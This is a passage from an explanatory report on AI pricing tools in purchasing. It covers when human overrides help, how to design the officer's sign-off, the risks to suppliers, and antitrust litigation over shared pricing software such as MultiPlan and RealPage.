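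A buyer cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an officer click "approve" on every refusal. European data protection authorities expect the officer to consider the relevant data and to have the authority and competence to change the result. The EU's highest court went further in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, holding that a credit agency's automated score can itself be the decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. The case was about consumer credit, but a vendor that sends a buyer maximum prices for individual tradespeople could face the same argument if the buyer's officers almost always follow them.

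## Do officers' overrides improve the outcome?

On average, overrides seem to make decisions worse, though they help when the officer has information that the tool lacks. Most of the evidence comes from shops, sales teams and laboratories rather than purchasing departments, so it shows the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

### Splitting the difference

The tool estimates that the bracket should cost 10.75, with a typical error of 0.22 if its sources are independent. Suppose an officer who has not seen that figure would have said 11.35, and that this officer's estimates are typically off by 0.60. (The officer's figures are invented.)

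Many people would split the difference and settle on 11.05. If the two errors are independent, the error of that average is:

½ × √(0.22² + 0.60²) = 0.32

Giving the officer's opinion half the weight produces a larger error than the tool's 0.22 alone. The opinion does contain some information, so a smaller weight can help. The best weight on the officer is the tool's squared error divided by the sum of the two squared errors, or 0.048 / (0.048 + 0.36), which is about 12%. That gives an estimate of 10.82 with an error of 0.21, barely better than the tool alone. If the officer's weight is above about 24%, the combination is worse than the tool.

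The weight can determine whether the officer accepts the supplier's price. With a limit at the 90th percentile, an estimate of 10.82 gives a maximum of 11.09, so the supplier's request for 11.20 is still too high. Splitting the difference gives a maximum of 11.46, so the officer would accept the request in full.

Even a 12% weight may be too high, because the officer's error is probably not independent of the tool's. An officer who looks up last year's order before forming an opinion is using evidence already included in the tool's estimate. Once the correlation between the two errors passes 0.37 (the ratio of 0.22 to 0.60), the officer's estimate should get no weight. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about advice from an AI to a person. In its model, the value of an AI recommendation depends on what it adds to the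 information the person already has, and people can lose by treating overlapping evidence as separate.

The best weight on an independent officer's judgment is higher if the tool is less accurate than it looks. If the tool's sources overlap, for example, its error would be 0.31 and the best weight on the officer would rise to 21%.

### A fire at the supplier's plant

Now suppose the officer hears that a fire has closed part of the supplier's plant. The supplier has to send the brackets out for coating, which adds 0.80 to each bracket's cost. The tool has no data on fires and still gives 10.75, although the right figure is now about 11.55.

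The table compares ways of combining the two estimates, assuming that the officer's own estimate takes full account of the fire.

| Method | Typical error, ordinary request | Typical error, fire |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| 12% weight on the officer | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| Half each | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Officer alone | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Tool, plus 0.80 if there is a fire | 0.22 | 0.22 |

No fixed weight works well in both columns. A weight that suits ordinary requests barely accounts for the fire, and a weight that accounts for the fire adequately adds too much guesswork to the other requests. The last method does well because the officer changes the tool's figure only to include the one fact the tool lacks. If the officer knows the cost of the fire only to within 0.30, the error in the fire case rises to 0.37, which is still the lowest in that column.

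An agent without information about a supplier's fire will bargain badly, even though the buyer has no duty to pay for the fire. The supplier's lowest acceptable price was somewhere between 10.20 and 11.40. The fire raises that range to 11.00–12.20, so the final offer of 10.90 is now certain to fail. The same formula gives a new offer of 11.30.

People tend to combine their own estimate with an algorithm's in the same proportion each time, whether or not they have useful information of their own. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong call this naïve advice weighting in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. In their online experiment, participants saw an algorithm's predictions while predicting demand for 20 products. Because they tended to use a fixed weight, they followed the algorithm too closely when they knew something valuable and not closely enough when they didn't, which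 increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

An officer with the same habit would override too little after the fire and too much on ordinary days. A company that only counts overrides could see a normal total and miss both mistakes.

### What overrides did to profits

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, tested overrides at a retailer of car spare parts, where merchants could overrule a decision tool. On average, their overrides reduced profitability, by 5.77% in the published version. Merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, but worse on mature and declining ones.

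This is likely because a tool has plenty of history for an old product and little for a new one, while a merchant may hear from customers about a new product's prospects. The bracket is more like an old product, since the company has bought it for years. An officer's judgement is more likely to help with a part that the buyer has ordered only twice.

#### Old habits at Zara

*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) shows where bad overrides can come from. It examines a tool at the fashion chain Zara that recommends clearance prices each week to maximise revenue. In each country, a manager makes the final decision with a small committee. A pilot in two countries in 2008 had raised clearance revenue by 5.8%, and the managers' bonuses depended on revenue, so Zara expected them to follow the tool without being forced to.

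In the winter 2010 sales, managers followed 61.0% of the tool's markdown recommendations in countries where Zara owned the shops, but only 46.4% in franchise countries. When they departed from a recommendation, they usually cut the price further. The median recommended markdown was zero, while the median markdown the managers chose was 19.9%.

After the tool arrived, managers kept cutting prices whenever the stock looked likely to outlast the sale, and kept merging price groups so that they had fewer decisions to make. Each extra week that the stock would last made a manager about 0.9 percentage points more likely to depart from the tool, although leaving some stock unsold can bring in more revenue than cutting the price until everything sells.

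A purchasing officer could easily have a habit of this kind. An officer who always meets the supplier halfway would settle the bracket at 10.60, midway between 10.00 and 11.20. If the supplier had opened at 11.60, the same officer would have paid 10.80.

The Zara study is better evidence on why people override the tool than on how overrides affect revenue. By winter 2013, managers followed the tool more often and revenue had improved, but other changes over the previous three years may have helped.

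#### A copy of the salesperson

In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer worked with an American metals retailer whose salespeople set a price for each order. They modeled each salesperson separately, estimating how that person's past prices depended on factors such as the cost of the metal, the size of the order and the identity of the client. Each model then applied that salesperson's rules to new orders.

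In a trial of more than 2,000 quotes over eight working days, software randomly chose which quotes came with the model's price recommendation. Salespeople could ignore the recommendation, but when they saw it, they moved their prices towards it, and profit per product line was $10.95 (11%) higher.

The model had less information than the salesperson and no better strategy, so its advantage must have come largely from consistency. Its decisions were not swayed by the last phone call or a bad morning. An officer might accept a 6% rise from one supplier on Monday and refuse an equally good case on Friday. A model of the officer's usual decisions would reveal the inconsistency, but it would also repeat any mistake the officer makes regularly.

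Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer then simulated arrangements that they could not try on real customers:

| Who sets the price | Simulated profit, compared with salespeople |
|---|---|
| The model, for every quote | +4.9% |
| The model or the salesperson, whichever a second program expects to do better | +7.8% |

The second program mostly gave salespeople the complicated orders, such as those with many items or metal that needed processing. These gains are less certain than the 11% because they depend on an estimate of whether customers would have accepted prices that nobody offered them. The 11% comes from a different comparison over only eight days, so it does not show that giving advice works better than dividing up the orders.

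#### Two people's jobs, or one

Evidence from radiology also supports dividing the work between people and AI. In a working paper, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight and ignored the overlap between those predictions and their own information (abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration*, 2023). They found that unless these mistakes can be corrected, the best arrangement is to give each case to either the radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

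Agarwal and Moehring (2025) reached a similar conclusion for fact-checking. The best policy they found automates the cases where the AI is confident and sends the uncertain ones to people, who also see the AI's prediction. Once the confident cases were automated, showing people the prediction added almost no benefit.

Both results are evidence against the most common arrangement in purchasing software, where an officer sees every recommendation and approves or changes it. But in radiology and fact-checking, researchers can often establish the right answer afterwards. This is harder in supplier pricing, so it is also harder to tell whether a pricing tool's high confidence is justified.

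### Discretion without software

An experiment with public purchasing in Pakistan suggests that giving officers less freedom in general is not safer, even if their judgement often makes a tool's decisions worse. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat, 2020) describes the experiment, which was run with the government of Punjab and about 600 procurement officers. The researchers randomly chose some officers to receive more authority over their purchases and reduced the authority of the officials who monitored them.

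Officers with more autonomy paid about 9% less, with no loss of quality. They saved more where the monitor tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year. According to VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary of the research, checks before each purchase probably do more harm than good in many places, and governments should consider combining greater autonomy with rigorous audits afterwards.

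The experiment did not include a pricing tool, so it does not show that officers estimate prices better than software. They may have paid less simply because they could buy on time. The experiment does show that an approval step adds cost. For the bracket buyer, waiting three weeks for a second approver to agree to 11.05 could cost more than the 0.02 by which that price exceeds the maximum, especially if the supplier withdraws the offer.

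### Approving without checking

Requiring an officer to approve every deal can also fail, because the reviews take too long. Suppose a company has 2,000 negotiations running at once and an officer spends three minutes on each. One round of sign-off takes 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of full-time work, and some offers will expire before the officer reaches them. If the officer has to approve every offer instead of every deal, and the talks last three rounds, sign-off takes 300 hours.

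Three minutes is also very little time. Pactum estimates that checking one price request by hand takes two to three hours, about fifty times as long. An officer could notice a ridiculous price in three minutes, but a coded price check would catch that anyway. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention a textbook that pricing algorithms pushed up to $23 million, and goods that software put on sale for £0.01, which cost some small sellers up to £100,000. Nobody will spot in three minutes that a supplier with a price of 11.05 would have taken 10.60, because 11.05 looks normal.

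A heavy workload affects people differently. At Zara, each additional price group made managers of the company's own countries 2.6 percentage points more likely to depart from the tool, because they went back to their old rules when they were busy. Franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely to depart from it, though the evidence for this is weaker. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that franchise managers may have been more willing to leave difficult cases to the tool because they did not work alongside colleagues who also used it. They also cite an experiment by Snyder and colleagues in which workers relied more on an algorithm when they had more to do.

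*On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers*, a University of Salzburg summary of research by Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, reports that hotel managers struggled to adjust room prices because they received so many recommendations. A company therefore has to decide what happens to recommendations that nobody reads. If the software needs approval, unread deals will pile up and suppliers will have to wait. If it approves deals automatically after 24 hours without a response, some will go through without human review in busy weeks.

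The approval rate is a poor measure of whether officers are checking the recommendations. If 3% of the 2,000 recommendations are seriously wrong, an officer who approves all of them without looking is still right 97% of the time. A high approval rate could mean that the tool is good or that the officer has stopped reading. One way to tell is to slip in a few recommendations with deliberate mistakes, before any message goes to a supplier, and count how many the officer catches. This takes few resources, but its effect on purchasing officers is untested.

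### Designing the sign-off

#### Asking for what the tool does not know

Most approval screens let the officer accept the tool's price or enter another. It would be better to ask how much the price should change to account for information the tool did not use. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proves mathematically, for simplified models of forecasting, that asking for this adjustment gives more accurate predictions than asking for a separate forecast, because a separate forecast includes all of the person's random error about facts the algorithm already uses.

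Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong found much the same in experiments. When they told participants which inputs the algorithm used, prediction errors fell by 25%, even if participants couldn't see how it worked. When they also steered participants towards departing from the algorithm only on the basis of private information, errors fell by 34%.

For the bracket, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
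|---|---|
| Tool's estimate | 10.75, typical error 0.22 |
| Evidence used | steel index, past orders, benchmark |
| Evidence not used | accidents, strikes, the supplier's order book |
| Officer's adjustment | +0.80 |
| Reason | fire at the plant; coating now done elsewhere |
| Source | supplier's letter and the coating firm's quote |

The officer needs to know only whether the tool's inputs could have reflected the fire, not how the tool works. The evidence therefore favours a plain list of inputs over a more detailed explanation of how each one affected the price. The form also protects against double counting, since an officer who wants to add 0.30 "because steel is up" can see that the estimate already includes the steel index.

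#### Showing the error

Agarwal and Moehring found that people underused the AI's predictions more because they overrated their own accuracy than because they doubted the AI. Showing the tool's error alongside its estimate would help an officer judge whether 10.75 is reliable or a guess, but it may not correct the officer's overconfidence in their own figure. An officer who is sure of 11.35 will not change it on learning that the tool's error is 0.22.

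The officer might respond better to a line saying that his or her own past estimates were off by 0.60 on average. There is some indirect evidence for this from Zara. In 2011 the company began showing managers the revenue measure that the tool was maximising, which had no significant effect. A year later it added each manager's own result from the same week of the previous year. The share of cases in which franchise managers followed the tool then rose by 9 to 10 percentage points relative to managers of countries where Zara owns the stores. The rise was 15 points among those who had followed it least.

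Zara made both changes everywhere at once, so this was not a randomised trial. The idea also remains untested for supplier prices. A shop manager can look up last year's revenue, but a purchasing department would first have to decide how to score an officer's estimates.

#### Choosing which cases to review

The officer could spend fifteen minutes on each of 200 selected deals instead of three minutes on each of the 2,000, which would cut the review time from 100 hours to 50. As an invented example, suppose 60 of the 2,000 recommendations are seriously wrong, a hurried review catches one mistake in three, and a careful review catches four in five. The hurried review would find 20 mistakes. If the 200 selected deals contain 42 of the mistakes, the careful review would find about 34.

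This gain depends entirely on which deals the software selects. If it picked the 200 deals at random, they would contain about 6 mistakes, and the officer would find 5. A careful review of 200 deals finds at least as many mistakes as a hurried review of every deal only if those 200 contain at least 42% of all the mistakes.

The studies suggest that officers should review purchases where the software is unsure (Agarwal and Moehring), complicated orders (Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer), and products with a short history (Kesavan and Kushwaha). The buyer should also include purchases where a mistake would be expensive, even if the software is confident.

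But if officers reviewed only the cases where the tool is uncertain, they would miss prices like TransDigm's, because a part with one supplier and a steady price history looks easy for software to price. So the rules should send sole-supplier purchases to an officer who has time to ask for cost data, even when the tool reports a small error.

A random sample of the remaining deals would show what the rules miss, but it has to be fairly large. If a company checks 50 deals and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could plausibly still be as high as about 6%. That upper limit falls to about 1% after 300 deals without a mistake, which a company could collect over several rounds.

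#### Learning from overrides

A log of overrides is useful only if someone later records how each deal turned out. Even then, overridden deals are hard to compare with the rest, because officers choose which cases to override. If they raise the price mainly when suppliers have real problems, the overridden deals will look expensive even if every override was right. And when the officer pays 11.55 after the fire, nobody learns whether the supplier would have accepted 11.03.

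*Human Machine Interaction in Pricing* describes two trials that Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran at the online retailer Zalando, where algorithms price most products and managers can overrule them. The trials covered more than 700,000 products. One focused on products for which a profit forecast predicted that managers' interventions would do badly.

A purchasing team could run a gentler version on a random tenth of low-value deals where an officer wants to pay more than the tool's maximum. The agent would offer the maximum first and wait two days before using the officer's price. If suppliers often accept the lower price, the officers are overriding too readily. If they refuse and the deals still close at the officer's price, the overrides are probably sound. This design is also untested, and it would be a bad idea for purchases where a delay could stop production.

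Companies tend to question large overrides and let officers make small ones freely. The log may also show that this rule is wrong. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer cite a study of sales forecasts in which large adjustments improved accuracy and small ones did not. An officer who adds 0.80 usually has a definite reason, such as a fire, while one who adds 0.05 may just want to have contributed something. But Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite another setting in which only small departures helped, as well as experiments in which people were more willing to use an algorithm if they could adjust its output slightly. So a company might allow small overrides to keep officers willing to use the tool, without expecting the overrides to save money. Large ones still need checking because they cost more if the officer is wrong.

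#### Blame

Suppose the officer is only 70% sure that the fire has raised the supplier's costs. If it has, refusing to pay 11.55 means using the second supplier at 11.60 and losing another 0.80 a unit while production waits. Refusing then costs 0.85 a unit more than accepting, or 17,000 a year. If the fire made no difference, the supplier would have taken 11.03, and paying 11.55 wastes 10,400 a year. On average, overriding the tool saves 0.7 × 17,000 − 0.3 × 10,400, or about 8,800 a year.

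Three times in ten, an officer who overrides the software will pay 10,400 too much, and there will be a signed record of the decision. An officer who follows the software and loses 17,000 can blame the software. If the company punishes only failed overrides, a sensible officer will not mention the fire.

The company can reduce this problem by judging an override on the evidence the officer had at the time, such as the coating firm's quote. It can also ask the same questions of an officer who knew about the fire but followed the tool. None of the experiments tested such a rule. Zara deliberately left its managers free to overrule its tool, and many did so out of habit. Removing the penalty would therefore probably lead to more useful overrides, but also more unhelpful ones.

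## What are the risks for suppliers and for competition?

A saving for the buyer is lost revenue for the supplier. This is usually a normal result of bargaining, and a supplier that asks for a 12% price increase when its costs justify 8% has little reason to object. Pricing tools can do more harm if the price no longer covers the cost of the supplier's machines, or if a small supplier has no one to dispute the price with. They can also harm competition if rival buyers take their maximum prices from the same software.

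### Prices below the supplier's full cost

Steel, labour and energy for one bracket now cost the supplier 8.30. Suppose that rent, office staff and the eventual replacement of its press add another 1.50, so the full cost is 9.80 before any profit. In earlier examples, the supplier would refuse anything below 10.20. But a supplier with no other work for the press may accept 9.50, because each bracket still brings in 1.20 more than its steel, labour and energy cost. That price leaves it 0.30 short of its full cost on each bracket, or 6,000 a year, which it can most easily cover by putting off replacing the press.

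If the tool is scored on savings, 9.50 would count as a success because it is 1.70 below the request, but the cost of the worn press would probably fall on another department's budget later.

Suppose a price of 10.20 a unit would have kept the supplier financially healthy. By paying 9.50 for two years, the buyer saves 28,000. If the supplier then closes, the buyer pays a second supplier 11.60 a unit, including switching costs, and loses another 0.80 a unit to production delays. The total of 12.40 is 2.20 a unit more than the buyer would have paid at 10.20, or 44,000 more in the first year.

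On these figures, the low price still pays off unless it raises the supplier's chance of closing by more than about 64 percentage points. If the buyer also counts two more years of paying the second supplier 11.25, the threshold falls to about 33 points. A buyer with several good suppliers can therefore argue that keeping one of them in business isn't its job and that inefficient suppliers ought to lose work, but this argument is much weaker when replacing the supplier would take a year.

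The earlier floor of about 9.40 would not flag this problem, because the agent could accept 9.50 without human approval. A floor at the estimated full cost without profit, here 9.80, would send the deal to an officer.

#### Evidence that suppliers leave

Most of the evidence that pricing tools drive suppliers out of business comes from lawsuits over American health care. MultiPlan, whose parent company renamed itself Claritev in 2025, recommends how much health insurers should pay doctors and hospitals that have no contract with them. This recommendation works much like a maximum supplier price.

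The Arizona Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) that low payments have closed medical practices and reduced the quality of care. It also alleges that MultiPlan's algorithm sets a fixed price for each type of procedure regardless of quality. If so, a doctor who spends longer with each patient earns nothing extra for it.

Doctors and hospitals suing MultiPlan in Illinois make similar claims, according to Judge Matthew Kennelly's *Memorandum Opinion and Order on motions to dismiss* (2025). They allege that underpayment has closed or nearly closed several providers, and that two of these blamed MultiPlan by name. The trust winding up Verity, a Californian group of six hospitals that went bankrupt in 2018, also says that MultiPlan contributed to the group's failure, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Embattled MultiPlan scores antitrust win as California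 court tosses case*.

No court has tested these claims at trial, and most of the people making them want damages. Hospitals also fail for many other reasons. No study appears to compare closures among suppliers that face a pricing tool with closures among similar suppliers that don't, so nobody can say how large the effect is.

A vendor's fee can make the risk worse if it rises as suppliers are paid less. The Arizona Attorney General's Office alleges that MultiPlan charges insurers a fixed percentage of the difference between the doctor's bill and the amount paid. At a hypothetical 10%, cutting the payment on a bill of $1,000 from $400 to $300 would raise the fee from $60 to $70. A buyer of pricing software could hold back part of the fee for a year and reduce it if faults or late deliveries increase.

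### Small suppliers and a large buyer's agent

A large retailer's agent can run thousands of negotiations at once and walk away from any of them. The supplier may have no other customer that large and no way to contact a person who can change the offer.

In this situation, a high acceptance rate is weak evidence that the offers are fair. The doctors suing MultiPlan describe its offers as take-it-or-leave-it, yet providers allegedly accept the first offer more than 95% of the time. Under MultiPlan's terms, a doctor who accepts cannot bill the patient for the rest of the charge.

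Suppose a doctor bills 1,000 for treatment that normally costs 600. MultiPlan offers 400 now, and the doctor thinks there is a 35% chance of getting the full 1,000 by pursuing the patient. The expected income from refusing is 350, so a sensible doctor takes the 400. Kennelly similarly reasons that a guaranteed partial payment will usually beat the possibility of full payment. The 64% of suppliers that reached agreement with Walmart Canada's chatbot may have liked their deals or just had no better alternative.

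US antitrust law gives a supplier little help against a single strong buyer. Long Island Anesthesiologists once got 40% of its revenue from one health plan for public employees. According to Becker's ASC's *New York anesthesia practice loses antitrust suit against UnitedHealthcare, MultiPlan*, the practice alleged that the plan's payments fell by roughly 80% after the plan decided that a different law governed them. If the plan still provided 40% of the practice's revenue then, the drop would have cut total revenue by about a third.

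In February 2026, a federal appeals court rejected the practice's claim that UnitedHealthcare and MultiPlan had conspired to lower rates. According to Bloomberg Law's *MultiPlan, UnitedHealth Beat Appeal Over Reimbursement Rates* (2026), the court accepted that low rates may injure such providers but said "that injury is not an antitrust injury." It also said that insurers may bargain aggressively.

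#### Extra protection for food suppliers

Food suppliers have more protection in the UK and the EU. The UK's Groceries Supply Code of Practice applies to retailers with more than £1 billion a year in UK grocery sales. These retailers must deal with suppliers in good faith and without duress. They may drop a supplier only for genuine commercial reasons, and must first give reasonable notice and written reasons.

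A supplier can ask a senior buyer to review a retailer's decision to stop buying its product, and can discuss the decision with the retailer's compliance officer. So if a supermarket's AI agent threatens to stop buying a dairy's cheese, the agent's decision cannot be final.

The Code does not set prices. In 2022 the Groceries Code Adjudicator, who enforces it, issued seven "golden rules" for how retailers should handle requests for cost price increases. The rules do not cover how much a retailer should pay, so a retailer could follow them and still refuse most of an increase.

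EU Directive 2019/633 protects food suppliers with annual sales of up to €350 million when they deal with larger buyers. It forbids buyers to change agreed prices unilaterally or to retaliate against suppliers that use their rights. It also sets payment deadlines of 30 days for perishable food and 60 days for other food, so an agent that always asks for more time to pay could break the law when it buys perishable food. Countries can add stricter rules. Italy, for example, bans electronic food auctions in which the lowest bid from one round becomes the starting price for another.

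Neither the Code nor the Directive mentions negotiation by software, but a buyer would find it hard to argue that an agent acting on its behalf is exempt. Neither protects the bracket maker, because it doesn't sell food.

#### What small suppliers can gain

Buyers' best reply is that many small suppliers, including those in Walmart's Canadian pilot, did not negotiate with the buyer before. A chatbot lets them ask for terms such as faster payment or a longer contract, which they may value more than a slightly higher price.

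As calculated earlier, getting paid a month sooner is worth more to the bracket maker than it costs the buyer. A two-year order could be worth even more if it persuades a bank to lend the bracket maker money for a new press. But the bracket maker gains only if the buyer has allowed the agent to offer these terms.

There is little evidence on what suppliers think of automated negotiation. About 75% of Walmart's suppliers preferred negotiating with its chatbot, according to a Bloomberg report that PYMNTS summarised in 2023. The figure came from Walmart, and suppliers have a reason to answer favourably when asked about their largest customer. Some may also have been comparing the chatbot with having no contact from a human buyer at all.

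In the Chinese field experiment described earlier, suppliers quoted higher prices to a plain chatbot than to people, which suggests they were less enthusiastic about dealing with it. No independent survey appears to include suppliers who refused a chatbot's offer or lost the work.

Giving suppliers access to a person need not take much staff time. If 5% of 2,000 suppliers ask to speak to someone and each call takes fifteen minutes, the calls take 25 hours in total. But the person needs authority to change the offer, or the supplier will only get the same answer again.

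### Competing buyers with the same maximum price

Suppose two manufacturers buy similar brackets, and a bracket is worth 11.60 to each. One supplier needs at least 10.80 per bracket. If the first manufacturer offers no more than 10.70, the supplier can go to the second, which might pay 11.00. The first manufacturer then has to raise its offer or do without.

If both buyers use the same tool and it gives both a maximum of 10.70, the supplier gets no order, although either buyer would have gained from paying its price. Another supplier, with a minimum of 10.40, still sells its brackets, but for 10.70 instead of 11.00, so it loses 6,000 a year on 20,000 units.

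Suppliers that the tool forced out could sell elsewhere if only one buyer used it, but they may have nobody else to sell to if buyers share a maximum price.

#### The MultiPlan case

American insurers used to base payments to out-of-network doctors on "usual, customary and reasonable" rates, taken from what doctors in the same area charged. Insurers typically offered 80% to 90% of that rate. In 2009, New York's attorney general reached settlements with UnitedHealth and other insurers over a database that produced unusually low rates, and the insurers had to use an independent one for five years.

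As those five years ended, insurers moved to MultiPlan. Its Data iSight software calculates a payment from the provider's costs and the median payment for similar services, and the resulting payments tend to be lower than the older benchmarks. An insurer can add its own ceiling, such as 250% of what Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, would pay. MultiPlan also offers to negotiate with the doctor.

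Doctors and hospitals allege that more than 700 payers, including the 15 largest, had contracts with MultiPlan, and that MultiPlan processed over 80% of out-of-network payments in 2019. In June 2025, Judge Kennelly let their main antitrust claims proceed. He did not decide whether MultiPlan had done anything wrong, because at that stage a judge has to treat the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true.

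A contract between an insurer and MultiPlan is not by itself an agreement between competing insurers. The plaintiffs therefore need to show a "hub-and-spokes" agreement, in which the insurers (the spokes) coordinate through MultiPlan (the hub). Kennelly found three parts of their account plausible:

- The insurers all moved from the older benchmarks to MultiPlan, though not at the same time.
- An insurer that paid much less than its rivals would risk doctors turning its patients away and customers leaving. Low payments make more sense if the insurer knows that its rivals are doing the same.
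- MultiPlan passed information between clients. One executive told UnitedHealth that MultiPlan could bring it "back into alignment with its primary competitor group", and MultiPlan's papers described the ceilings that clients typically chose.

However, Kennelly was not persuaded that the algorithm pooled insurers' private data, because MultiPlan stated in its papers that it used only publicly available data. The Arizona Attorney General's Office alleges instead that insurers supply private data to a database they can all access. If the case goes to trial, evidence about the software could settle this.

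Purchasing software may still raise competition concerns when its algorithm uses only public data. A vendor that tells the bracket buyer "most of your competitors cap steel increases at 6%" has passed on useful information about rivals, even if the algorithm uses only a public steel index.

The insurers reply that each had its own good reason to use MultiPlan, because it lowered costs. Claritev told Healthcare Dive that the lawsuits have no merit and would raise prices for patients and employers. Either point may be true, but Kennelly says that if the insurers did agree on prices, lower prices would not excuse the agreement, since US law treats price-fixing between competitors as illegal in itself.

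The litigation was continuing in autumn 2026. The Illinois case includes more than 100 providers' complaints, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *5 health system vs. payer lawsuits to watch*, and Arizona filed its own case in June. That month the Illinois court barred Claritev and the insurers from using an "unclean hands" defence, which relies on the plaintiffs' own misconduct (Ferrarin, 2026, *Claritev Can't Use 'Unclean Hands' Defense In Antitrust MDL*).

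Courts have also disagreed on whether an insurer's payment to a doctor is a price. A California appeals court held in September 2026 that it is, and revived a case against MultiPlan, according to *Calif. Appeals Court Revives Antitrust Suit Against Claritev* (Varona, 2026). A purchasing company would find it hard to argue that the 10.70 it pays for a bracket isn't a price.

A similar case is proceeding against Zelis, another company that recommends payments. On 30 September 2026 the judge dismissed the claims against the insurer Aetna because the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that it used Zelis's tools (Clough, 2026, *Aetna Escapes Zelis Repricing Tool Antitrust Case*). So plaintiffs need evidence about each buyer, and a general complaint about the industry may not be enough.

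#### The defence that users can override

MultiPlan's clients argued that they could depart from its rates and that they used the software in different ways. A company whose officers can pay 11.05 when the tool recommends 10.70 would make the same argument.

US enforcers reject this as a complete defence. In a case involving the casino company Caesars, the FTC and U.S. Department of Justice (2024) argued that competitors may not agree on the starting point for their prices, whatever they finally charge. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2025) applies this argument to buyers, in this instance the insurers in the MultiPlan case. It says joint use of an algorithm to set starting or maximum prices can count as concerted action, even if users have some discretion over how often to follow it. The department took no position on whether the insurers had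 done this.

Kennelly also looked at what insurers did in practice. The plaintiffs alleged that MultiPlan's rates often went straight to doctors with few or no changes. Aetna's contract obliged it "not to reduce" a rate that MultiPlan had negotiated. In his view, the freedom to change rates doesn't show that each insurer decides for itself if nobody uses it.

Kennelly says that an agreement to keep prices within a range below the market price is the same, for antitrust purposes, as an agreement on one price. An example would be two rival manufacturers that would each have paid 11.00 for a bracket, but agree to follow a tool that gives one of them a maximum of 10.60 and the other 10.80.

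But freedom to override can still help a buyer when there is little other evidence of an agreement. In August 2025 another federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a case against Las Vegas hotels that licensed the same pricing software but did not have to accept its recommendations. The Justice Department had supported the guests who brought the case. By then, the guests had dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with one another, so the decision does not settle what happens when buyers know that their rivals have joined.

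A company's own records may therefore matter more than its policy. If officers depart from the maximum in 40% of cases for their own reasons, the company has some evidence of independent decisions, but at 1% the right to override looks theoretical. This conflicts with the last section, because a company that restricts overrides to prevent bad ones also weakens this defence. The conflict arises mainly when the company shares a tool with its competitors, since a company whose tool uses only that company's data has much less need for the defence.

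#### The RealPage settlement

In the RealPage case, the US government alleged that competing landlords gave private data to RealPage, which makes software that recommends rents, and used the software to align their prices. A maximum price shared by competing buyers is the equivalent on the buying side.

In 2026, a judge approved the settlement between RealPage and the Justice Department, according to WSOC-TV. RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing. One of RealPage's lawyers said the settlement blessed the legality of the company's past and planned changes to its software, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*.

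The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out the terms, which are the most detailed public guide to what enforcers will accept from a shared pricing tool. The right-hand column shows how they would apply to the bracket.

| Rule for RealPage | Equivalent for a purchasing tool |
|---|---|
| A recommendation may use only the landlord's own private data and public data, with narrow exceptions | The 10.70 comes from the buyer's own orders and quotes and from public indexes |
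| Private data used to train the model must be at least 12 months old and not from a current lease | The model learns only from old contracts that have ended |
| The software may not hinder overrides | The officer can easily pay more or less than 10.70 |
| Each landlord sets its own limits for automatic acceptance | Each buyer sets its own limits, with no default from the vendor |
| Limits on price rises and falls must be symmetrical | The tool can raise its maximum as fast as it lowers it |

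A benchmark that shows the bracket buyer what other manufacturers are paying now would fail the first test. But the settlement does not bind vendors of purchasing software, and the department says the right limits on data depend on the industry. A 12-month delay makes sense for apartments because most leases last 12 months, but a steel contract may run for three years, so a price from its first year could still be current.

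The settlement requires both freedom to override and limits on data, which suggests the department thought neither was enough alone. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the department can extend this by up to 18 months.

The wider case continues, and North Carolina's own claims were still active when WSOC-TV reported the judge's approval. The landlord Greystar had settled with several states for $7 million the year before. Another landlord agreed to the *LivCor Consent Judgment* (2026) in June, also without admitting wrongdoing.

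#### California's AB 325

California has added a rule on shared pricing software to its main antitrust law. Assembly Bill 325 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing*. It covers a "common pricing algorithm", which the law defines as any method that two or more persons use and that "uses competitor data" to influence a price or commercial term, as quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability*.

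A tool seems to fit this definition if two buyers of brackets use it and it includes competitors' purchase prices. Paul Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* quotes a statement that businesses with their own proprietary tools are unaffected.

Using a common pricing algorithm is not illegal in itself. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) explains that lawmakers dropped an earlier plan to ban algorithms that rely on competitors' nonpublic data. The final law forbids using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of an illegal agreement. It also forbids coercing someone to adopt a price or term that such an algorithm recommends.

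The ban on coercion could matter to suppliers. If a large buyer tells the bracket maker to accept the shared tool's 10.70 or lose all its business, the quoted wording does not make clear whether that is coercion or just hard bargaining. A buyer would be unwise to assume that the rule protects only other users of the software.

AB 325 also makes it easier to start a lawsuit. A complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out the possibility that the companies acted independently. The plaintiffs must still prove their case, but a company may have to spend more on lawyers before it can get a weak case dismissed.

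#### Data with less risk

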